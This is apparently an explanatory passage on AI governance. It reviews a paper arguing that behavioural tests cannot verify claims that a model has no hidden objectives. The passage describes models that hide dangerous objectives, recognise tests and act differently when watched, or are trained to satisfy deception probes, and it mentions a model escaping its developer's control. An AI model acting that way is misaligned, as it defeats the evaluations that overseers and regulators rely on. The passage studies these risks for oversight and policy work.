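Better rules on independence and disclosure may still not be enough to verify some safety claims. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that governments increasingly want evidence about properties that testers can't establish by watching what a model does, such as whether it has hidden objectives. The paper calls this mismatch the audit gap, formally defined as the distance between the level of access that a rule's accepted evidence assumes and the level that independent evaluators can normally get. Its scale of access levels adds document review and access by the state to the black-box, grey-box and white-box levels described earlier.

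Their main argument is that a model that hides a dangerous objective during tests produces the same record as a model that never had one. Both are equally likely to pass, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a clean result can't distinguish them, however many attempts the lab makes. Imperfect hiding is also a serious problem. Suppose a model does harm in 1 of 100 attempts in real use but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Its measured rate is then 1 in 1,000, and its chance of passing the invented lab's 520 attempts rises from 0.5% to 59%.

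Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural testing for claims about bias, specified kinds of robustness, and whether a model has a particular ability. The invented lab's narrow claim, that four kinds of attack rarely succeed, mostly belongs in this group. The audit gap would apply if the lab also claimed that its model would never secretly work against its users.

One review covered 21 instruments, including laws, voluntary codes, a vetoed bill and company policies, and rated each by how well outsiders could check the claims involved. Green meant that outsiders could check them routinely, amber that they could check them partly, and red that they would need access they don't currently have. Sixteen instruments were rated amber, three were rated red, and one had no rating. Only Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, was rated partly green, because it mostly involves claims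 that tests can support.

The ratings are less well supported than the argument. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal texts. One of those four was for SB 53, which they say has no mechanism for civil penalties, although the statute sets penalties of up to $1 million. They also list the same kinds of accepted evidence for SB 53 and the EU's Article 55, but rate SB 53 red and Article 55 amber.

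SB 53 is also a poor example of the gap because it requires a developer to summarise its risk assessments, not to prove that its model has no hidden objectives. The law counts a model escaping its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, so an assessment should consider it. But a developer could comply by reporting honestly that its tests found nothing and couldn't settle the question. The Illinois audit mostly avoids the gap too, since records can show whether a company followed its framework.

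The argument is stronger against the EU Code, because signatories must conclude that the risks are acceptable before they release a model. They must also allow a safety margin for tests that fail to draw out a model's abilities. This is sensible, but a company can't work out how large the margin should be from the behaviour of a model that may be hiding abilities.

This also applies to the White House accord, in which each company promises to "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a claim about what a model will never do. The tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that OpenAI and AISI could each run a serious evaluation of this behaviour and rank the same two models in opposite orders.

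Seth and Sankarapu want laws to state what behavioural tests can establish, and they propose a voluntary trial that adds evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple program trained to recognise a pattern in the model's internal activity. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, probes with those error rates would raise about ten false alarms for each deceptive response they caught.

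In the proposed trial, an independent body would set the pass marks before the evaluation, and the evaluator would publish the outcome even if it couldn't reproduce the lab's evidence. Seth and Sankarapu think secure hardware could already support probes on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they think the full set of methods is not yet feasible for the largest models. They also warn that a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe without making it safer.
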